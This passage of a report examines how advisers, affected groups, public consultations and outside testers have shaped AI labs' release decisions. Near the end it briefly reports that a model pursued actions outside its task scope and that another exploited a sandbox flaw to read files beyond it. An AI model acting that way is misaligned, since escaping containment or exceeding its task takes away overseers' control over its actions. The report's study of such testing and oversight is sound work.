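
Within hours of OpenAI introducing its council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He had not warned his own staff, so he probably had not asked the council either. OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its council of wellbeing advisers on its plans for an erotic mode in ChatGPT, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access to it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead despite their concerns. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against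 erotic mode* summarises the Wall Street Journal report that revealed these events.

The council's members started with different views of AI. De Choudhury had told the New York Times that a bond with a machine could be better than no connection at all, and Johansen had written that AI had great potential in mental health support. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, another member, thought that using such unreliable technology with children was of "immense ethical concern". Their advice was harder to dismiss as a matter of temperament because they all opposed the same product despite these differences.

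The error rate of OpenAI's age checks also supported the council's worry about minors. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages instead of checking identity documents, and its system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have exposed up to 12 million of them to erotic chats. OpenAI planned to limit the feature to text, which a spokesperson described to the Journal as smut, not pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. That limit did not address either of the council's objections.

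OpenAI postponed the launch again in early March, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay. It still intended to release the feature. On March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature still had no launch date.

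Several explanations compete for the credit:

- Training was harder than expected. When engineers used sexual material to train the models, they also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.
- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".
- Some employees doubted that the work fitted the company's mission.
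- The advisers had warned of emotional dependence.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) partly credits the advisers but suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* names only employees and investors. Investors could point to the recent example of xAI's Grok, whose users had flooded X with sexualised images of real people, some of them minors. TechSpot reported that legal threats and regional bans had forced xAI to make changes.

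The timing favours a business explanation. In the same few days, OpenAI closed Sora and scaled back shopping in ChatGPT, and the council is not known to have opposed either product. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Gus Hurwitz, a law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, said he saw the retreat first as a "pure business decision" by a company that did not want to scare potential investors. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, pointed instead to growing public pressure over children's safety and mental health.

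But OpenAI's own plans reflect the council's main concern, which was emotional attachment. The company told the Financial Times that it would carry out long-term research on attachment and sexually explicit chats before deciding about the product. The advisers may have given OpenAI the argument it used once it had other reasons to stop.

The release was withheld, the highest grade on the outcome scale, but there is only weak evidence that the council caused this. In January, the consultation was close to performative on whether to launch at all, because OpenAI told the members it had already decided. Their unanimous vote became public only because the Journal found out. An executive's criticism apparently had no more effect. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy and had criticised the plan, left OpenAI in disputed circumstances, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult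 mode will 'be able to safely relax*. Because the reasons are disputed, the departure is poor evidence of retaliation.

### Why Voice Engine stayed restricted

Two years earlier, a much looser group of outsiders seems to have changed a launch more directly. OpenAI's Voice Engine imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI built it in late 2022 and began demonstrating it to senior policymakers from around the world in the summer of 2023, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). A GZERO Media commentator recalled reading a paragraph aloud at a small meeting around that time, then hearing their own voice say things they had never said.

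OpenAI had planned to launch its voice cloning tool on March 7, 2024, with access for about 100 developers, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*. On March 29, it announced only a small preview, which about 10 developers had received. A spokesperson said the company had scaled back the release after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives (The Japan Times, 2024).

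The evidence of outside influence is better here than for the Cornell researchers and GPT-2, because OpenAI dropped an earlier plan and named the feedback as the reason. The launch's audience changed, though only OpenAI has attributed that change to the feedback. OpenAI did not identify the people it listened to, so nobody can ask them whether they wanted a smaller preview, better safeguards or no release at all. It is also unclear whether OpenAI gave a teacher's view as much weight as a senator's.

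OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gave misuse as the reason for caution, particularly in an election year. Thousands of voters in New Hampshire had just received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). Several start-ups already sold voice cloning, according to the same report, so OpenAI was giving up sales by waiting. A company may also be cautious to protect its reputation or avoid regulation, but no one at OpenAI has given either reason.

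So consultation best explains the smaller preview, and risk best explains why the limits lasted. A few months later, OpenAI restricted GPT-4o's speech to preset voices. In December 2025 it gave more business customers access to voice cloning, but Salama (2025) wrote in *Updates for developers building with voice* that access was still limited to eligible customers "to ensure safe use". By October 2026, any developer could create a new voice from a written description, but OpenAI's instructions for developers still required anyone copying a real person's voice to have OpenAI's approval and a recording of that person reading a consent statement.

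Because OpenAI was worried about fraud, patients outside its early partner organisations had to wait for Voice Engine, even if they needed it. One early partner, Livox, which makes a communication app for people with disabilities, used it to offer non-verbal people more natural voices. At another, a Rhode Island health system, doctors used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a video she had made for a school project.

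### The artists who leaked Sora

OpenAI also gave visual artists, designers and filmmakers early access to Sora, its video model, in 2024. On November 26, some of them put a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone use the unreleased model. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reported that they were protesting, in an open letter to "corporate AI overlords", against what they called exploitation.

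The artists wrote that OpenAI had invited them as testers, red teamers and creative partners but was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was useful to artists. They objected to working without pay and to pressure to say only positive things, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users*. By contrast, OpenAI had paid most of GPT-4's red teamers. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) reported that more than 600 artists signed the letter. The signatures show sympathy for the complaint, but not how many signers had used Sora.

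After artists leaked OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work, OpenAI cut off all the early users within hours. The company said that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on first, and that they took part voluntarily, with no duty to give feedback or use the tool. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) quotes no example of a safeguard that an artist changed.

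Both sides could be right, because an artist can help improve an editing feature while also lending credibility to a product that may take work from other artists. In a later account of the protest, Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction described the real dispute as whether artists can shape generative AI or merely supply it with data and credibility. Nothing in OpenAI's reply suggests that it had asked the artists whether to release Sora.

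The protest did not visibly delay Sora's launch, as OpenAI opened it to paying subscribers less than two weeks later, on December 9. The protest's clearest effect was that artists who had been happy to test the model lost access too.

### Sora 2 and the owners of voices, faces and characters

OpenAI gave film studios and talent agencies a little notice before it released Sora 2, with a new video-sharing app, on September 30, 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the day before that OpenAI had spent the past week telling them how the product would work. Users would be able to generate copyrighted characters unless the owners opted out. Living people were supposed to give consent before anyone used their face, but OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures.

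In a week, a studio could protect its own characters but had little chance to argue against the rule. The arguments came after launch, as they had in 2024, when many listeners thought a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson.

| Who complained | What gave them leverage | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlett Johansson, May 2024 | Lawyers' letters and worldwide publicity | Withdrew the Sky voice |
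| Film studios and other owners of characters, October 2025 | Copyright, and licences that OpenAI wanted | Promised owners finer control, closer to an opt-in rule |
| The estate of Martin Luther King Jr., October 2025 | King's standing, and a claim to control his image | Paused videos of King and let other estates ask for the same |
| Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, October 2025 | Likeness rights, backed by a union and major talent agencies | Strengthened the safeguards against copying voices and faces |

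Altman announced the new approach to characters on October 3, three days after launch. Later that month, OpenAI issued joint statements with King's estate and with Cranston's side, so the evidence for those two changes is of the strongest grade, agreement between the parties. Cranston's case was partly about enforcement, because OpenAI's rules already required his consent and the app had produced videos of him anyway.

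Johansson's case shows how much a person's standing can matter. OpenAI began choosing ChatGPT's voices in May 2023 and worked with professional voice actors, talent agencies, casting directors and industry advisers, but this did not prevent the dispute. OpenAI maintained that another actress had recorded the Sky voice, and some people quoted by Fortune (2024) wondered why it should then remove it. Ben Parry, an AI researcher, warned that people might start demanding the removal of other voices over a vague resemblance. The actress who recorded Sky was also an affected worker, but she was less well known than Johansson, and OpenAI removed her work from the product.

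The studios could offer OpenAI deals as well as threaten it. Disney later agreed to license Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters to OpenAI for three years and planned to invest $1 billion in the company. The deal collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, before either company had paid anything. An independent illustrator may own copyrights too, but is unlikely to have a catalogue that OpenAI would negotiate for.

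### Where advocacy groups appear

Records of major releases rarely mention organisations that represent children, disabled people, workers or minorities. OpenAI's 2025 account of its outside testing lists the council and the physician network among its advisory groups, but names no child-safety, disability, labour or civil-rights organisation. The company's Voice Engine announcement mentions "civil society" partners without identifying them.

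Child safety is the best represented of the four. Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of everyone.AI, a non-profit concerned with AI and children, sits on OpenAI's council, but as an individual expert. Anthropic has gone further by naming an organisation whose feedback, by its own account, changed its safeguards. When it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it wrote that it had used feedback from Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, to update its classifiers and adjust its models.

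Other child-safety work reaches the public before it visibly affects a product. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group found failures in five key areas. The group could warn parents and regulators, but it had no power to hold the product back.

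In the Voice Engine case, OpenAI heard about disability from a software company and a hospital system rather than an organisation run by disabled people. They could show OpenAI what the tool did for their users and patients. A disability-rights group might have raised other matters, such as who should control a synthetic voice once a patient depends on it.

In 2025 OpenAI appointed the labour leader Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the first farmworkers' union in the United States, to a commission on its philanthropy rather than its models. The members had 90 days to make suggestions, and their advice was not binding, according to Value The Markets' *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*. SAG-AFTRA did influence Sora 2, but only after its release. OpenAI names no civil-rights organisation in its accounts of adult mode, Voice Engine or its health advisers, even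 though it had acknowledged since GPT-4 that its models could reproduce prejudice against particular groups.

### The power to sue, strike or call a regulator

People with a legal claim got quick results from OpenAI. It changed its approach to characters within three days of launching Sora 2 and restricted videos of King within about two weeks, but it continued with adult mode for roughly two months after its own council unanimously objected. Lawsuits also gave investors a reason to dislike adult mode. OpenAI faced at least eight over users' deaths by March 2026 and told investors they were among the main risks to its business.

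However, legal rights help some people much more than others. Johansson could object to a voice that sounded like hers, but a narrator who expects to lose work to synthetic voices in general has no obvious claim against any particular one. The law also tends to act after harm has happened. Every complaint in the table came after launch, and the studios, as copyright holders, had received only a week's notice before launch.

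Strikes are even harder to use. Actors can refuse to work for a film studio, but OpenAI does not depend on them to run its models. SAG-AFTRA instead worked with talent agencies and relied on likeness rights and public attention. The Sora artists had a little more leverage because OpenAI wanted their feedback and approval, but they were unpaid volunteers, and the company could finish the product without them.

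Advice alone has worked when it helped a lab do what it already wanted to do. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to give better answers to people in distress, and the physicians told it what those answers should look like. The Voice Engine case is the main exception, because educators and creatives helped persuade OpenAI to give up a planned launch. Policymakers agreed with them, though, in a year when voters were already receiving fake calls from the president.

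## Surveys and deliberative exercises with the public

Labs pick their professional advisers individually, but when they consult the public, they or their research partners usually recruit large numbers of people, often selected by age, gender and place, so that the group resembles a population. None of the main exercises is known to have changed whether, when or to whom a lab released a model, though two changed the rules for how models behave.

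| Exercise | Who took part | What it asked | Furthest known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2023) | 1,002 Americans | What rules should a chatbot follow? | One principle added to the rules for Claude 3 |
| Democratic Inputs (OpenAI, 2023) | Ten funded teams, each meant to involve at least 500 people | How could the public set rules for AI? | A new research team at OpenAI |
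| DEF CON red teaming (2023) | More than 2,000 conference visitors | Can you make these chatbots misbehave? | Research data and findings for the companies |
| Community Forum on generative AI (Meta, 2023) | 1,545 people in four countries | What principles should guide chatbots? | Material for planning |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four answers is best? | Changes to OpenAI's rules for model behaviour |
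| Industry-Wide Forum (six companies, 2025) | 503 people in India and the United States | How should AI agents be used? | None named |
| Public Record (Anthropic, 2025) | 51,993 Americans | What do you hope for and fear, and who should decide? | None named |

### The public's rules for Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles. During training, a grader model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and Claude learns from those choices. Anthropic's employees wrote the original principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how, in 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

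Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275 statements.

Polis also sorts people into groups with similar voting patterns, and here it found two. To choose among the statements, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used a score called group-aware consensus. For a statement *s*, it multiplies the estimated chance that a random member of each group agrees:

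GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

If 95% of group A and 80% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.76, which is above the cut-off of about 0.72, so it would be included. If everyone in group A agrees but only half of group B does, the statement scores 0.5 and is excluded, even if group A is much larger. The researchers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work on a document of similar length and density.

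This score protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also drops the questions that divide people most. Some participants wanted an AI to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted the reverse. Neither statement made the final list. Anthropic still had to decide how Claude should handle such questions, without guidance from the exercise.

About half the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's constitution put more weight than Anthropic's on balanced information and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained a small research model on each constitution, and the two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotype bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

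Anthropic then used one principle from the exercise in a commercial product. It told the Claude models it released in March 2024 to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, according to *The Claude 3 Model Family*. This is documented influence on how a released model behaves, though Anthropic is the only source for it. The principle did not affect Anthropic's decision to release Claude 3. The other new ideas in the public's constitution are not known to have been used beyond the research model.

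At least one participant raised a question about release. The moderators removed a statement that AI "should be restricted from those with a criminal record", which concerns who gets access to a model, and that is part of a release decision. A constitution only tells a model how to answer, so the process could not address access. Anthropic published the example itself and accepted that reasonable people could disagree with its choices.

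The sample was also only partly representative of the adult population. It matched by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the survey company's tools could not track. Participants had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in an early trial without this rule had submitted off-topic or meaningless statements. Huang and colleagues cite a survey finding that only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. The screening therefore probably excluded a large share of the public, including people who had never read about chatbots but could lose work to them.

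### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

OpenAI began its work on public consultation in May 2023, when its non-profit offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) suggested questions such as when an assistant should give medical advice or offer emotional support. The company limited the programme to model behaviour, where it could test a recommendation by changing a model and comparing the results. It did not intend the experiments' findings to be binding, "at least for now".

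In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". It described the grants as a first step towards that oversight, but they gave the public no part in any deployment decision.

One team's process produced guidelines that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States, even on vaccine information. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) also reported that, after deliberating, participants often became more hopeful about the public's ability to help guide AI.

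Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so the date of a survey could affect its result. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. A team in the Philippines found that speech recognition tools, including OpenAI's own Whisper, performed poorly on languages such as Tagalog, which made it harder to transcribe participants who spoke those languages and to use their views.

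OpenAI next formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. When a company representative told a VentureBeat journalist about the plan, the journalist "immediately giggled" at the idea of a business with products to sell taking on democratic governance. The team later influenced the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed some of the changes in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), and OpenAI ran a more ambitious exercise that August.

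For that exercise, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. They didn't have to read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, then compared the model's rankings with the participants'. The two agreed about 80% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025).

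That figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches the public's views. The ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, and OpenAI thought this had probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the Spec.

Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a person and others by an AI model. Internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

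LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, describes OpenAI's main decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models could write political content for a broad audience. It did not adopt two changes that participants had supported. It declined to allow political content tailored to particular people because it feared this would help campaigns manipulate voters individually and on a large scale, and it postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

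OpenAI got opposite advice on erotica from two groups within about five months, with its wellbeing council unanimously opposing adult mode in January 2026. The groups had considered different questions. The survey participants compared individual answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had not weighed erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance, the two concerns the council raised. Neither group's advice clearly decided what happened to adult mode.

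### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has used a slower method called Deliberative Polling, in which participants answer the same questions before and after they read briefing material, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. The difference between the two surveys shows how far information and discussion changed their views. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has helped Meta run its forums, which first covered climate misinformation and bullying in virtual reality, and later AI.

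Meta's first forum on generative AI took place in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to *Navigating the Future of AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. By the end, most participants accepted chatbots that seem human, or that use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as people are told. Broxmeyer (2024) reported in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that opinion on some questions moved by as much as 20.5%. Meta would therefore have received noticeably different advice from an ordinary poll of the same people.

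Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote that the company's teams were reviewing the findings because they "can help plan for future work", but did not name any feature that had changed. Meta says more generally that it uses the forums to inform product and policy decisions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes another forum, held in October 2024, on how AI agents should interact with users and personalise what they offer.

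By November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal had joined Meta in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from India and the United States. Academics and non-profits checked the briefing material for balance, according to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk work but wary of using them for complicated medical or financial tasks. They became more open to those uses if the user had to approve the final step.

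A company could act on that last finding by refusing to release an agent that makes payments without the user's approval. None of the six companies has announced such a rule in response. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", so Cohere took them as support for what it was already doing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the findings without naming a product that changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the six.

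### Public red teaming at DEF CON

In August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, took 50-minute turns trying to make chatbots from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, give false, biased or dangerous answers. The White House had backed the event as a public assessment of existing AI systems. The results could lead to fixes, but they came too late to affect the original launches.

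DEF CON opened red teaming to far more people than a lab would normally invite, but people who attend a hacker conference are not representative of the public. The organisers also asked them to find faults, not to judge how many would be acceptable. This made the event more like invited red teaming than a public vote.

### Asking the public and asking users

Anthropic's largest surveys differ mainly in whom they could reach. For the Public Record, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) then weighted the answers to match the US population by state, age, gender, education, and race and ethnicity. For example, if people without a degree make up 60% of a population but only 50% of a sample, weighting counts each of their answers 1.2 times and each graduate's 0.8 times, so that each group's influence matches its share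 of the population.

Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the pollster has measured. YouGov recruits from an online panel, so the survey misses people who are not online. Panel members may also be more at ease with technology than other people of the same age and education. OpenAI's grant teams found something similar with their own online recruits.

The other survey reached 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, speaking 70 languages. Anthropic questioned them with Anthropic Interviewer, its tool for in-depth interviews at scale, according to the company's *Inviting hard questions* (2026). These users could describe what Claude did for them, and they came from many more places than the Public Record covered. But neither weighting nor a larger sample of users could make the survey represent people who don't use Claude, because it included none.

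The Public Record found that about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, and that they were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. A lab that listened only to its keenest users would underestimate how anxious other people are. On regulation, though, the heaviest users had similar views to the public, with 74% wanting the government involved, compared with 71% of the public.

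Americans had little confidence in the companies that currently make release decisions. The survey asked whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used:

| Institution | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

No institution had the trust of a majority, and far more people wanted the government involved than trusted it to decide. Someone who distrusts the federal government may still prefer its rules to a company's own. Asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% put holding companies legally liable for harm among their top three choices, and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Fewer chose independent watchdogs with real power (29%) or slowing development for safety (27%).

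Anthropic called the results a baseline and pointed to policy proposals it had recently published, including one that would let the government block or recall dangerous AI. It did not say the survey had prompted these proposals.

In July 2026, Anthropic invited anyone to send it hard questions about AI and promised to report publicly what it was doing about them and where it might fall short. These reports would help outsiders see which concerns led to no change, a record that most consultations lack. But Anthropic decides what counts as an adequate response.

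### Why participation rarely reaches products

People who work inside labs have described why it is hard to act on the public's views. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI, draws on interviews with 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at companies developing AI, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside experts. Most interviewees supported participation, but it gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

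One obstacle was the time staff would have to spend building relationships with communities before they needed anything from them. Many staff also had no training in this kind of work, and it was unclear whose job it was. Individual employees started projects on their own, often without knowing that colleagues had tried something similar, and their companies rarely rewarded them for it. Some companies saw publishing their methods as a commercial risk.

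Many interviewees worried about exploiting the people they consulted. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" after a company disliked what participants had said. This is a clear case of performative consultation, though it is a single account, and neither the interviewee nor the company is named.

General-purpose models are also harder to consult the public about. People can give useful opinions about a tool for booking hospital appointments because they can picture what might go wrong. That is much harder with a model that might write poetry, diagnose a rash or attack a bank. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general terms, but the company did not think it had learned anything useful.

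The study is small and probably too favourable to the industry. The researchers sent 47 direct invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in participation or responsible AI. Even they could describe few real projects, so their colleagues elsewhere were probably doing less. The interviews also predate all the public exercises on AI models described here, and some of the findings need revising in light of those exercises.

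Secrecy now seems less of an obstacle, since Anthropic and OpenAI both published data from their consultations. OpenAI also partly addressed the problem of general-purpose models by showing people specific prompts instead of asking about AI in the abstract. The shortage of skills remains, and Anthropic's researchers doubted that they could have trained a model on the public's constitution without close help from the method's inventors.

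The finding about power has held up best. A company could ignore the results of either a survey or a deliberative exercise. Groves and colleagues place surveys at the bottom of Arnstein's ladder and deliberative methods near the top, which would put Meta's forums well above Anthropic's Public Record. But careful deliberation gives a lab better-informed opinions without giving participants more control over how it uses them.

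### Values, technical risk and who sets the limit

One argument for keeping the public out of release decisions is that citizens should choose a model's values while specialists judge its dangers. A random sample of citizens can say whether a chatbot should take sides in politics, but not whether it would help someone grow a virus. They also can't see the classified information or unpublished test results that a specialist might use.

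OpenAI's 2025 exercise partly supports this view. Its internal reviewers considered dangers that could not show up in the participants' rankings, such as whether a permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. Each participant chose between four answers in a single conversation, while the company has to consider the effects of the same rule across millions of users. If OpenAI had adopted the majority's preference, it might have allowed political messages tailored to each voter.

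One argument for consulting the public is that specialists can estimate a risk, but their expertise does not tell them how much risk other people should accept. A biologist can help estimate how likely a model is to cause an incident with more than 50 deaths, one of OpenAI's measures of severe harm. Whether the threshold should be 50 deaths or five, and what benefits would justify the risk, depends on what people value. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues for deliberation on a similar principle, that people affected by a policy should have a say in it.

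The forecasting done for GPT-4 is an example of where the line between technical and value judgements might fall. The forecasters' prediction that a further delay would ease the race between labs was a technical judgement that few members of the public could have improved on. But OpenAI then decided for everyone whether that benefit was worth six months without GPT-4.

This division of labour would be hard to apply. Few people have a settled view of how much risk of disaster they would accept, and the changes of opinion in Meta's forum suggest that their answers would depend on what they had just learned. Whoever wrote the briefing material would therefore have considerable influence. Outside checks like those at the 2025 forum would help, but specialists would still have to explain risks they disagree about.

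Choosing which dangers to measure also involves values. Job loss was the most common fear in every state in Anthropic's survey, and 64% of Americans shared it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for job loss. Specialists could measure that risk, but a lab would first have to decide that it mattered enough to affect a launch.

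## Releases with little outside testing, and gaps in the record

Most of what is known about outside testing comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more about it than many of their competitors. An account based on those two alone would make consultation look more common than it is. Four of seven leading developers name outsiders who tested a recent flagship model before release. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, name none.

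### What seven companies disclose

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It draws on company documents, press reports and a survey that five of nine developers answered, and covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the table below uses newer evidence, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and METR's (2026) summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2. The other rows show what each company had disclosed by early June, though several have since released newer models.

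| Company and model | Outside testers named | Tested before release | Change credited to outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, UK AISI | Yes | Repairs after internal and external jailbreak tests |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR, UK AISI | Yes | None known |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Yes | None known |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Yes | None known |
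| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not stated | None known |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | Not stated | None known |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | Not stated | None known |

OpenAI's entry in the last column is the only positive one, but it is vague. The company describes jailbreak testing "and remediation" without separating what outsiders found from what its own staff found. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked, so it must have fixed some, but readers can't tell how many. UK AISI found that Astra would still pursue actions outside the scope of its task, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, but OpenAI released the model anyway. The finding had no visible effect, so it rates as disclosure only on the outcome scale.

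METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, 47 days before Anthropic launched the model on November 9. That left far more time to act than with GPT-5, which launched six days after METR's preliminary results. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. However, METR had tested an early snapshot, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

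UK AISI resumed testing Anthropic's models with the same launch. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, which had never happened with an earlier Anthropic model. In October, the White House lifted its block on British testing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on UK AISI's tests in the next system card. A "yes" in the table can therefore become a "no" from one version to the next for reasons unrelated to the model.

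Mythos 5.1 had other outside testers. One of them saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. In the system card, Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. Anthropic did not name the tester in that passage, so readers have only the company's view of how serious the incident was.

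Google and Meta disclose more than they did in 2025. Google's testers covered weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, but Google wrote the summary of their findings and had the final say over it. Google and OpenAI each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks. Even three weeks is 15 business days, fewer than the 20 in the European code.

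Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark ended before the model was widely used inside the company, but OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended when employees were already using that model widely. The order matters because a model can do damage before launch, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. For Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral said nothing publicly about outside testing and did not answer the survey, so it is unclear whether they arranged any. Chinese companies also work under a regulatory system that shapes what they disclose, and an official review might never appear in a model card. For xAI, the lack of disclosure is stronger evidence that no outside testing took place, because the company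 publishes cards in the same style as its American rivals but did not specify any outside testing for Grok 4.1. It signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, so its later models may have had government tests.

### Late and missing documents

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in spring 2025 before publishing a model card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about the results of its risk assessments. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published the card. The spokesperson mentioned internal development tests and "assurance evaluations", which left it unclear whether anyone outside Google had been involved.

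Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, at least two weeks after the model's release. Google called the model a preview and planned to publish a detailed technical report only when the 2.5 series became generally available. Waiting makes sense while the product is still changing, but people who use a preview face the same risks as people who use the finished version. An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune found the card meagre. He also worried about Google's plan to publish only one fuller report per model family, because versions retrained for coding or hacking can behave quite differently from the original.

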